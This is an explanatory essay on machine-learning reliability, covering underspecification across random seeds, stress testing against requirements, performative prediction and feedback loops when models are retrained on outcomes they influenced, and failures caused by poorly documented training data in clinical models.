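In Tempe, the designers left a case out of the rules. A similar gap can arise in a training procedure, even if nobody writes a bad rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same error on held-out data. The procedure looks for a model with low average error on cases like those in training, but it doesn't distinguish between the many models that come close to the minimum. Which one it returns can depend on the random seed, the number that determines the model's random starting values and the order of the training examples.

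The simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Growth of 0.1 a day fits β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 equally well. In a city of a million people, the standard equations give a peak of about 153,000 people infected at once for the first pair and about 15,000 for the second. More data from the early weeks would not show which pair is right, because their predictions differ only later.

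To look for the same problem in real systems, D'Amour and colleagues retrained models with small arbitrary changes, checked that the test scores stayed the same, and then ran stress tests. One system checked retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, and tested them on 287 images from a type of camera not used in the training data.

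The AUC varied more between the ten versions on the new camera than on the 3,712 ordinary test images. The new camera's test set was smaller, which produces more variation by chance, but the difference was still significant in a test that allowed for this (p = 0.007). Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras and clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic using the new camera could get quite different risk estimates depending on the random seed used in training.

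D'Amour and colleagues' parallel result for a skin-disease model is weaker. Across ten versions of the model, accuracy varied more than expected by chance for one of four skin types (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, the probability that at least one would look that unusual by luck is about 11%, and they call the analysis exploratory.

The experiment on patient records used data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The model predicts every six hours whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. The researchers trained 15 versions, with five random seeds for each of three designs of the network's basic unit. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure that rewards catching cases without raising false alarms.

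Doctors diagnose this injury from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have it measured in a routine morning panel of tests, but doctors order extra measurements at other hours for patients they are worried about. The time of a test is therefore a clue to the doctor's suspicion, as are the cultures and antibiotics in the sepsis records. The stress test shifted each patient's whole record by a fixed number of hours, and a harsher version also deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

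The scores fell and spread out, especially under the harsher version. Two models that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so the hospital could have required models to ignore the time of day without losing accuracy.

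Underspecification is a property of the training procedure and exists before the data change, though it is easy to confuse with distribution shift because new data often reveal it. Retraining with several random seeds helps to tell whether it caused a failure. If the retrained models fail in different ways, the training data did not determine which behaviour they would learn. If they all fail in the same way, the training data are probably misleading, as they were for some skin-cancer models that learned to rely on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so any model that made the best use of those images would rely on it and would fail in a clinic where lesions had not yet been marked.

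### Larger pretrained models

Developers now usually start from a model already trained on a large general dataset and adapt it with a smaller amount of their own data. D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger classifier pretrained on many more images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

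| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Pretraining on more images made the classifier much more accurate on difficult pictures, but did not consistently make its copies more alike. The copies varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast. Pairs of BiT copies disagreed on 25% of the objects in unusual settings, compared with 51% for pairs of ResNet-50 copies. This comparison favours BiT, because all 30 of its copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the final stage of training.

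The random seed used in pretraining matters too. The researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and adapted each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another. A company that builds on a single published model may therefore inherit behavior that depends on the model's seed, as may everyone else who uses it. BERT and BiT are tiny by 2026 standards, so these results are weak evidence about how much of the problem remains in current models.

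### Turning a requirement into a test

The first step is to write down the conditions in which the system has to work, which engineers of automated driving call the operational design domain. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes treating the test data as the specification. Before anyone collects images, the developers and their customer would agree on each condition's share of the data and the performance required under that condition. The shares and requirements below come from the paper's illustration, and the results in the last column are invented.

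| Condition | Share of test images | Pedestrians the model must recognise | Pedestrians it recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 90% | 96% |
| Fine night | 30% | 85% | 90% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 90% | 92% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 85% | 50% |

If pedestrians are spread across the conditions in the same proportions, the model recognises 88.8% of them overall, slightly above the required average of 88.0%, but it misses half of the pedestrians on rainy nights. Only a separate requirement for each row would stop its release.

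D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test, one of which is scoring each condition separately. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as images from the new camera. A contrastive test changes one input at a time and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

The next step is to work out what the training data must contain. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, tried this with two Siemens engineers on a prototype that detects cooling faults in electric motors. The original requirement was simply that the system should raise an alarm when the cooling of an indoor motor is abnormal. The engineers knew that a broken fan blade makes the motor vibrate and can also reduce cooling, and that a warm room affects the temperature sensor. Together they drew a diagram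 of these causes and derived more specific requirements:

- Training data must include mechanical faults that cause vibration without a cooling fault.
- Training data must cover different room temperatures and include typical sensor noise.
- The model must not diagnose a cooling fault from vibration alone.

Heyn and colleagues also derived a stress test and a monitor from the diagram. The stress test creates faults at several room temperatures and checks that the model detects them equally often. The monitor runs after deployment and checks whether vibration and room temperature have started to correlate. The two should be unrelated, so a correlation would mean that an assumption behind the specification no longer holds. This was a demonstration, and they did not measure whether the extra requirements made the detector more reliable.

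The developers then train several models, confirm that their ordinary scores are similar, and run the stress tests on all of them. If one seed in five produces a faulty model, a set of three models has about a 49% chance of including a faulty one, and a set of ten has about an 89% chance. Picking the model that does best on one stress test may not help with another, because D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between most of their language tests. Averaging the models may also fail, since some of them may have learned the wrong thing.

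The organisation needs to repeat these tests whenever it retrains, because a new run can produce a different model that is equally accurate overall. Comparing discrimination and calibration, as the developers of Scotland's admission score did, is a sensible check, but two models can match on both and still differ for an unusual group of patients.

After deployment, somebody has to watch for conditions outside the specification. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), leaves the cause blank, so the case isn't evidence of a specification gap. It does show how a company can change the permitted conditions before changing the software. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its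 3,791 cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was raised.

### Where this breaks down in practice

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Many had trouble specifying what data they needed. One had a requirement to collect data in varying weather and did not know what that meant. Another asked, "How much in rainy conditions, and how much should be in snowy situations?" Several described choosing data by habits that had developed over time without proper documentation. Without such a record, a team cannot trace a failure on a rainy night back to a decision about the data.

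Monitoring was difficult for other reasons. Models often output a confidence score, but the engineers did not know how it related to the chance of a mistake. One engineer could not inspect a model because the supplier kept the details secret. Cars also have little computing power to spare. A monitor that double-checks a model's detections can also reject correct ones along with wrong ones.

Safety standards offered limited help. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in cars, covers acceptable failure rates for hardware but prescribes only a development process for software. Companies therefore tend to put a conventional monitor around the model and base the safety argument on the monitor. One interviewee objected that safety should come from the model and the monitor together. Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and the companies helped choose who took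 part, but the complaints are specific enough to be credible.

### Tasks that nobody can fully specify

A more basic objection to all of this is that people use machine learning for tasks such as recognising pedestrians because they cannot write rules complete enough to program those tasks directly. Kuwajima and colleagues accept much of this objection. Pedestrians may be old or young and may carry bags or umbrellas, and no list of such variations will ever be complete.

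This is a good argument against demanding a complete specification, but a partial one can still prevent a lot of harm. Developers don't need to define every possible pedestrian to require that the software expect people to cross away from crosswalks. A hospital doesn't need a full theory of kidney disease to require that moving a record by six hours should barely change the predicted risk. Written rules for how chat assistants should behave are also partial specifications.

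The objection is stronger when requirements interact. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest measuring how complete a test set is against a catalogue of computer vision hazards, which had 1,469 entries when they wrote. A team might manage to test every entry, but the entries form more than a million pairs. The school bus failure came from a combination of this kind, and Waymo found it by monitoring its cars on the road.

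## Retraining on outcomes the model has changed, from 2020

A driverless car's prediction about a school bus doesn't change what the bus does, so Waymo could correct its software and test it again. This is harder for a lender or a hospital, because it treats people according to the prediction, and that treatment changes the outcomes used in the next retraining. Economists have worried about such forecasts for almost a century. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of the problem for machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

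### A different dataset for every model

Textbook machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a function D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that appears once people act on that model's predictions. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a case z, its average error in use, called the performative risk, is

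PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and shapes the cases. Retraining deals with these roles one at a time. An organisation deploys θₜ, collects cases from D(θₜ), and picks the θₜ₊₁ that best fits them. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model, and optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

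One of the paper's examples, given here with invented lending figures, shows the difference. A bank has two equally large groups of applicants. At a standard interest rate, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would default. The model predicts 50% + θ for the first group and 50% − θ for the second. A higher prediction means a higher interest rate, which causes more defaults, so the actual rates are 70% + 0.2θ and 30% − 0.2θ. If the bank starts at θ = 0 and keeps retraining, its predictions for the first group rise to 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, and settle at 75%. At that point 75% of the group do default, so further retraining changes nothing.

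But the stable model is not the optimal one. If the bank predicts that 83.3% of the first group will default, 76.7% do, so the prediction is almost seven points too high. The average squared error still falls, from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because the two groups' default rates have moved further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict. A bank that minimised performative risk would overstate the risk of its riskier borrowers and push more of them into default. Low error in use is therefore a poor specification for a lender, unless it values predictability in its borrowers more than solvency.

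### When retraining converges

Whether retraining settles depends on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity: how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity: how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum.
- S, the smoothness: how fast the slope of the error can change as the parameters or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues measure how far the data move by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the cases in one distribution must shift to turn it into the other. They prove that each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εS/γ. If ε is below γ/S, this factor is less than 1, and retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point. With a factor of 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance between two models about a thousandfold.

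The stable and optimal models also lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the highest rate at which the error can change with the data. So when feedback is weak, repeated retraining alone will bring an organisation close to the lowest error it could have achieved.

Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. In one counterexample, the outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower, so successive models alternate between 1 and 0 forever. This happens because the hard threshold lets a tiny change in the model cause a large change in the data. The 30% threshold caused the same problem at the hospital that called patients whose predicted risk of readmission was above it. A prediction fixed just above 30% would have kept the nurses calling, but it would have been ten percentage points too high every year.

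Another counterexample has very weak feedback. The error is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. If y is even slightly positive, the best fit is θ = −1, which makes y negative, and then the best fit is θ = 1. Retraining keeps switching θ between −1 and 1, however small ε is, because the error has no curvature in θ.

These conditions are hard to check because an organisation rarely knows D(θ) for a model it has not deployed. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, so it does not cover changes such as an ageing population or a new drug. The guarantee for finite datasets requires a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of features. A 2023 survey with the same main title as the paper, *Performative Prediction*, describes later convergence proofs for several competing models and for data that respond gradually,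 but these proofs also require the response to be regular enough.

### Hardt's stable signals

Many real feedback loops are strong. For example, a video platform's ranking may affect what people watch more than the quality of the videos does. In July 2026, Hardt, who developed the 2020 theory with three others, asked what retraining does when the loop is strong.

Let fₜ be the platform's current prediction of how long a visitor will watch a video. Suppose that the average time actually watched is s + βfₜ. The stable signal s does not depend on the model and might reflect the video's quality. The feedback strength β is the extra watch time that each predicted minute produces, because the platform gives videos with high predictions a better place. Retraining picks the number with the smallest average squared error, which is the mean, so

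fₜ₊₁ = s + βfₜ.

A prediction f that retraining leaves unchanged satisfies f = s + βf, which gives f = s/(1 − β). Each retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from this value by β, so the predictions converge only if β lies between −1 and 1.

To control stronger feedback, the platform can add a penalty δf² to the squared error, which discourages large predictions. The best fit is then the mean divided by 1 + δ:

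fₜ₊₁ = (s + βfₜ)/(1 + δ).

Now the distance shrinks by a factor of β/(1 + δ), and the limit is s/(1 + δ − β). With a signal of 1 and a first prediction of 0, the sequences are:

| Retraining | β = 0.5 | β = 1.2 | β = 1.2 with a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | 1.97 |
| Limit | 2 | none | 3.33 |

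The penalty restores convergence but leaves the predictions wrong. When the model predicts 3.33 minutes, people watch for 1 + 1.2 × 3.33 = 5 minutes. Without the penalty, the only prediction that retraining would leave unchanged is 1/(1 − 1.2) = −5 minutes, which is meaningless as a watch time.

Retraining preserves the order of the videos. Signals of 1, 2 and 3 lead to predictions of 3.33, 6.67 and 10, so a platform that only ranks videos still ranks them correctly. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality, and retraining still eventually settles on quality. With those weights, each retraining shrinks the distance from the limit by only a tenth, so it takes 22 retrainings to remove nine tenths of the initial error.

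This result is more hopeful than the runaway loops in the policing simulations, but it depends on two assumptions that those loops break or may break. First, Hardt's theorem allows the model to change how often each kind of case appears, but no kind may disappear from the data. The theorem therefore does not cover a lender with a strict cut-off or a police force that stops visiting an area. Second, the order is safe only if β is the same for every item. Suppose one video has a signal of 1 and a β of 1.2, while another has a signal of 2 and a β of 0.5. With a penalty of 0.5, their predictions settle at 3.33 and 2, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt's equations allow β to differ in this way, and the limit then need not follow the stable signal.

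In medicine β is often negative, because a high predicted risk prompts treatment. If s is a patient's risk without treatment and β is −0.5, the prediction settles at two thirds of s. A platform can tolerate this error in scale, but a doctor who treats patients above a fixed predicted risk would miss some whose untreated risk is above that threshold.

### Estimating feedback from two retrainings

The same equation gives a way to measure β. Without a penalty, the signal cancels when one subtracts successive predictions:

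β = (fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁)/(fₜ₊₁ − fₜ).

The predictions 0, 1 and 1.5 change by 1 and then by 0.5, so β is 0.5/1 = 0.5. The signal is then 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1, and the stable prediction is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the platform could go straight to 2 after two retrainings. With a penalty, β is the ratio of the changes multiplied by 1 + δ. For many videos, the analyst multiplies each video's second change by its first, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared first changes. An estimate clearly different from zero is evidence of feedback, even if the retraining does not converge.

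But the test assumes that nothing else is changing. On a platform with no feedback, tastes might shift so that the signal is 1 in the first period and 1.5 in the second. The predictions would also be 0, 1 and 1.5, and the formula would again give a β of 0.5. The opposite error is also possible. If β is 0.5 and the signal drops from 1 to 0.5, the predictions are 0, 1 and 1, and the estimate is zero. Hardt proves more generally that once the signal or the feedback varies over time, the ratio of successive changes no longer isolates β without further assumptions.

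Finite data add another problem, because Hardt's formula applies to models trained on unlimited cases. Random error in the middle model raises one change and lowers the other. This error alone pulls the estimate towards −0.5 when there is no feedback, the world is stable and each model is trained on separate data. A hospital could mistake that for a sign that its treatment works.

Randomising predictions avoids confusing feedback with outside change, as with the noise that Wager and colleagues added to live predictions. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test that can be run before any model exists. While collecting labelled cases, an organisation assigns predictions to people at random and checks whether their outcomes vary with the prediction. Any outside change affects everyone alike, whatever their prediction. The drawback is that somebody has to act on made-up predictions,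 which a lender might accept for small differences in interest rates but a hospital could hardly accept for septic patients.

### A stable medical model can be a harmful one

A stable model agrees with the data it produces, whether or not patients are better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' hypothetical clinic, which rationed radiotherapy by predicted survival, illustrates this once numbers are added. Suppose that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive that long with it and 20% without it. The two groups are equally large, and until now everyone has had the treatment.

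The model correctly predicts survival of 60% and 40%, and the clinic decides to treat only patients above 50%. Survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%, an extra 200 deaths per 1,000 patients, while the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model is now miscalibrated, since it still predicts 40% for that group. After the clinic retrains it, the new model predicts 60% and 20% and is perfectly calibrated, but the clinic continues to deny treatment to exactly the people who would benefit. The new model is stable in the sense of the 2020 theory, so every later retraining will produce the same predictions.

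Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC means harm. They consider two groups of patients. Before the model is deployed, either everyone or no one gets the treatment, and afterwards only the group with the higher predicted probability gets it. Only one group's care changes, so the change in AUC can be used to tell whether that group did better or worse.

| What the model predicts | Treatment before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
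|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome, such as survival | everyone | harmful | beneficial |
| Good outcome, such as survival | no one | beneficial | harmful |
| Bad outcome, such as a heart attack | everyone | beneficial | harmful |
| Bad outcome, such as a heart attack | no one | harmful | beneficial |

A manager who takes a higher AUC as a good sign and a lower one as a bad sign would be wrong in four of the eight cases. In numerical experiments, the AUC of harmful models could rise by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The researchers offer the table for working out afterwards whether a model did harm, not for approving new ones. It does not cover clinics that already varied treatment from patient to patient.

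Self-negating predictions can also settle at an unhelpful value. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, imagine a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, and doctors who treat more intensively when the score is higher. The score might settle at 30%. Doctors would then treat the patient less intensively than an untreated risk of 50% requires, which would leave the actual risk at 30% and make the score accurate.

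### Several models in one hospital

Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated how quickly such effects could damage models in intensive care. Using 130,000 real admissions to hospitals in New York and Boston, they simulated doctors acting on predictions of death or acute kidney injury, and varied how often the doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. They measured how much specificity the models lost with each threshold set to catch 90% of cases.

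In the first scenario, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after the hospital retrained it once. This is probably because doctors had saved some of the patients with the worst signs, which made those signs look less dangerous in the new data. The retrained model has to flag many more people to catch 90% of deaths. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, because a flagged patient whom doctors save counts as a false alarm.

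The second scenario involved no retraining. The hospital first used a model for kidney injury and later built its first model for death, which had 8% to 15% less specificity than it would otherwise have had. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the first model had already altered the second one's training data. A team that checks only whether its own model has been in use would miss this. In the third scenario, the hospital ran both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, since acting on one prediction changes the patient whom the other describes. Vaid calls the result a "model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*

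The ranges are wide because the results depend heavily on doctors' compliance and the treatment's effect, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The study found no updating method that worked everywhere. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the researchers advise developers to simulate their updating plan separately for each hospital.

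This study used real admissions but simulated the interventions and their effects. The other medical evidence on retraining is even further removed from clinical practice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used proofs and generated data, and Balcarcel and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Digital Health*, used hypothetical patients. In one of the hypothetical examples, a model warns of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, blood pressure does not fall dangerously low, and the model appears to exaggerate the risk.

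Hospitals have seen models go wrong after deployment. During the first wave of COVID-19, the pattern of sepsis alerts changed so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off, but the pandemic caused that change, not the model. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared outcomes for 6,217 adults with sepsis at two San Diego emergency departments before and after nurses began to receive alerts from the COMPOSER model. Other things also changed between 2021 and 2023, so any difference in outcomes may not be due to the alerts, and the study did not test a model retrained on the later records. The case that retraining damages hospital models is therefore strong in theory and in simulation, but none of these studies measured the damage in a working hospital.

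### Logging what people did with each prediction

The cheapest remedy is a better record. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, propose a minimum for any system whose forecasts lead to action. For the blood pressure model, each entry would contain:

- the time and the patient data available then
- the version of the model and the risk it predicted
- the rule that linked the prediction to a treatment
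- the treatment given, if any
- circumstances such as a shortage of beds or a doctor's decision to override the rule
- the blood pressure that followed

With this log, a hospital can see whether a fall in accuracy coincides with doctors following the model's advice, which would suggest that the treatment is working. Without it, an averted emergency looks the same in the data as a false alarm. The main difficulty in keeping the log is organisational, because the forecast, the decision and the outcome are often recorded in different software or even by different companies, and rules and model versions change between retrainings.

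The log still doesn't show what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. Retraining only on untreated patients doesn't solve this, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn. Doctors usually had a reason for not treating those patients, often that they looked less ill.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A hospital with a good log can use the model to estimate a more precise quantity, such as a patient's risk if nobody gives fluids in the next six hours. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the hypothetical risk, and Balcarcel and colleagues call the approach prediction under intervention. One method, G-computation, fits a model of the outcome that includes the treatment as an input, then computes each patient's risk with that input set to "no treatment".

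Suppose a hospital logs 1,000 patients with sepsis, half of them severely ill:

| | Given fluids | Not given fluids | Low blood pressure with fluids | Low blood pressure without | Low blood pressure overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 50 | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| Mild | 100 | 400 | 10% | 20% | 18% |

A model retrained without the treatment column predicts a 33% risk of low blood pressure for severe patients. If doctors give fluids only when the predicted risk is above 40%, they will stop treating these patients, whose risk without treatment is 60%. Comparing all treated patients with all untreated ones is also misleading. Low blood pressure follows in 26% of the treated and 24% of the untreated, so the fluids look useless. G-computation compares treated and untreated patients of the same severity and recovers the 60% risk.

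Like the corrections for selective labels, it works only if the record contains every important reason for treating one patient and not another, and if some comparable patients went untreated. Balcarcel and colleagues say that these models ideally need data from randomised trials, which few hospitals have for most treatments, and that they can require too much computation for live use.

The approach also lets a hospital estimate the benefit of treatment by subtracting the risk with treatment from the risk without it. A plain risk score does not show this benefit. In the table, fluids prevent 30 cases per 100 severe patients and 10 per 100 mild ones.

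### Withholding the score from a random group

Randomisation removes the need to know why doctors treated some patients and not others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set. The hospital picks some patients at random, computes no score for them, and trains the next model on their outcomes. Doctors still treat these patients as they would have before the score existed.

Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors use a score called ASPRE to help decide who should take it. With a holdout set, some women have no ASPRE score at their first scan, and their doctors decide whether to prescribe aspirin on ordinary clinical grounds.

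The ethical objection to a holdout set is that the hospital withholds a tool it believes in from some patients so that others can have a better one later. Some of the women without a score will probably miss out on aspirin that would have helped them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse. If the hospital never updates the score, or updates it on treated patients, the score becomes inaccurate for everyone, while a holdout set limits the harm to a small group. They even say that in many circumstances it is unethical not to use one.

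Their argument rests on how the costs grow. A biased score harms a roughly constant share of patients, so its total cost rises in proportion to the population N. They prove that the total cost of a well-sized holdout set rises only as N^(2/3). A simplified calculation shows where such a rate can come from. Let each of the n held-out patients cost k, and let the error of a score trained on them cost everyone else c/√n each. The total is about

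kn + cN/√n,

which is smallest at n = (cN/2k)^(2/3). If c and k are equal, a population of 100,000 needs about 1,360 held-out patients, or 1.4%. A population of 800,000 needs four times as many, which is only 0.7%.

This reply is convincing for a national screening programme with a modestly useful score. It is much weaker for a single intensive care unit, where the holdout set would have to be a large share of the patients and a missed warning can be fatal. It also compares totals, so it does not address the objection of a patient who does not want to be one of the 1,360. The method assumes that doctors treat held-out patients as if the score did not exist. But a doctor who has seen scores for hundreds of other women may have learned which features raise the score, and a second model elsewhere in the hospital can still influence the held-out group.

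A cluster-randomised trial reduces the first of these problems by giving the model to some wards or teams and not to others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider it the best test of whether a model helps patients, because it compares their outcomes directly, without relying on the model's accuracy. But Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients, treatments or model may have changed enough that the hospital has to test the model again.

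## Training data whose origins went unrecorded, from 2021

A hospital that logs its own predictions and treatments can work out how its data arose, but developers who train on somebody else's data have to rely on what its collectors wrote down. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) pointed out that machine learning had no standard way to document datasets, whereas every electronic component comes with a datasheet describing its operating characteristics and test results. They proposed that the creators of a dataset answer questions in writing about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others should use it for. Some questions cover known errors and duplicates, whether the people in the data gave consent, and whether the raw data still exist.

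Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in a datasheet's answers, because writing them is supposed to make the dataset's creators think about what they are doing. They also did not intend datasheets to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains. Later studies found that developers needed both the tracking and the proof.

### Data cascades

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews conducted between May and July 2020 with 53 people who build machine-learning systems for uses such as cancer diagnosis, lending and landslide detection. Twenty-three worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East or West Africa. The researchers found that 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data sets off further problems that often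 surface much later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

The cascades had four main causes:

- Changes in the physical world, such as wind moving a traffic camera (54.7% of interviewees).
- Too little knowledge of the field of application (43.4%).
- Conflicting incentives, as when a clinic adds data entry to a nurse's job without extra pay (32.1%).
- Poor documentation between organisations (20.8%).

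Only the last of these is mainly about missing records, and it affected about 11 of the 53 people, so the 92% figure is a poor measure of how often missing provenance causes trouble. All of the percentages are also rough, because the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and relied on what people told them.

A robotics team in the United States lost four months of medical data because metadata was missing and collaborators had changed the format without understanding the context. An engineer working on clean energy had no description of a power plant's timestamps and had to guess. The guess was wrong, so the plant's readings did not line up with the satellite images. Teams usually found such errors by chance, when somebody looked through the data by hand.

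### COVID-19 models trained on merged collections

Early in the pandemic, researchers rushed to train models to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers on such models that appeared between January and early October 2020. They found 2,212, of which 61 were relevant and described their methods well enough for a detailed review. None of the 61 presented a model fit for clinical use.

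About half of the papers (32) used public datasets. Anyone could upload images to many of these collections, so users could not confirm that the patients labelled as having COVID-19 had it. Other people then merged the collections and published the results under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". The compilers of one did not realise that one of its components already contained another. One team reported testing its model on outside data, but that dataset included both of the datasets used to train the model.

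Sixteen papers used the same collection of pneumonia X-rays for comparison with adult COVID-19 patients. All the patients in the collection were between one and five years old, which the papers commonly failed to mention.

### From a high test score to failure in a hospital

Suppose a merged collection has 10,000 image files, and half of them have an identical twin elsewhere in the collection. The developers put a random 80% of the files in the training set and test the model on the other 2,000. About 1,000 of the test files have a twin, and about 800 of those twins are in the training set. The model has memorised these 800 images and gets them all right, but it gets only 70% of new images right. Its test score is

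(800 × 100% + 1,200 × 70%) / 2,000 = 82%.

In a hospital every patient is new, so the accuracy drops to 70%, even though the model has not got worse and the patients may be typical.

A hidden difference between sources can do much more damage. Suppose 500 test images show adults with COVID-19 and 500 show children with ordinary pneumonia. A model that learns only to tell adults from children will get all 1,000 right. Suppose a hospital uses it on 1,000 adults with coughs, 200 of whom have COVID-19. The model flags everyone, so its accuracy is 20% and its AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

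Removing duplicates would fix the first problem but not the second, because no image in the second example appears twice. The developers would have to find out that the two groups came from different places, and then either match the patients' ages or test the model on data from a hospital that supplied both groups.

Age is only one possible clue. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which Maguolo and colleagues removed the lungs from the images. A model could still tell which collection an image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and almost 1, and could still predict COVID-19 diagnoses with an AUC of 0.68.

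Testing on images from another source is the usual safeguard, but only 13 of the 61 papers reported such a test, and one of those was the paper whose model had unknowingly been tested on its own training data. Roberts and colleagues did not try the models on new patients, so their review does not show how far accuracy would have dropped in practice.

### Patient data from nowhere

The problem continued after the pandemic. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology, was looking for data to build clinical prediction models with and found many datasets on Kaggle, a website that hosts data competitions. He searched for their origins and found "no information at all", according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026).

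Gibson, White and colleagues, in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two of these datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. According to Retraction Watch, 124 published papers used them. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9 on the provenance items of a standard reporting guideline, and journals have retracted seven articles that used them, according to QUT (2026).

The researchers told Kaggle that the data might be synthetic. Kaggle replied that the datasets were legitimate and broke none of its rules, according to the researchers' account in The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. The researchers found no policy document that cited any of the prediction studies, and are now trying to measure how many other models have the same problem.

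Missing provenance is a worse problem here than in the COVID-19 collections, where developers can remove duplicates or match patients' ages once they know about the fault. If nobody knows whether the stroke patients existed, a perfect score on held-out rows may only mean that the model has learned how somebody generated the table.

### Audits of licences and web images

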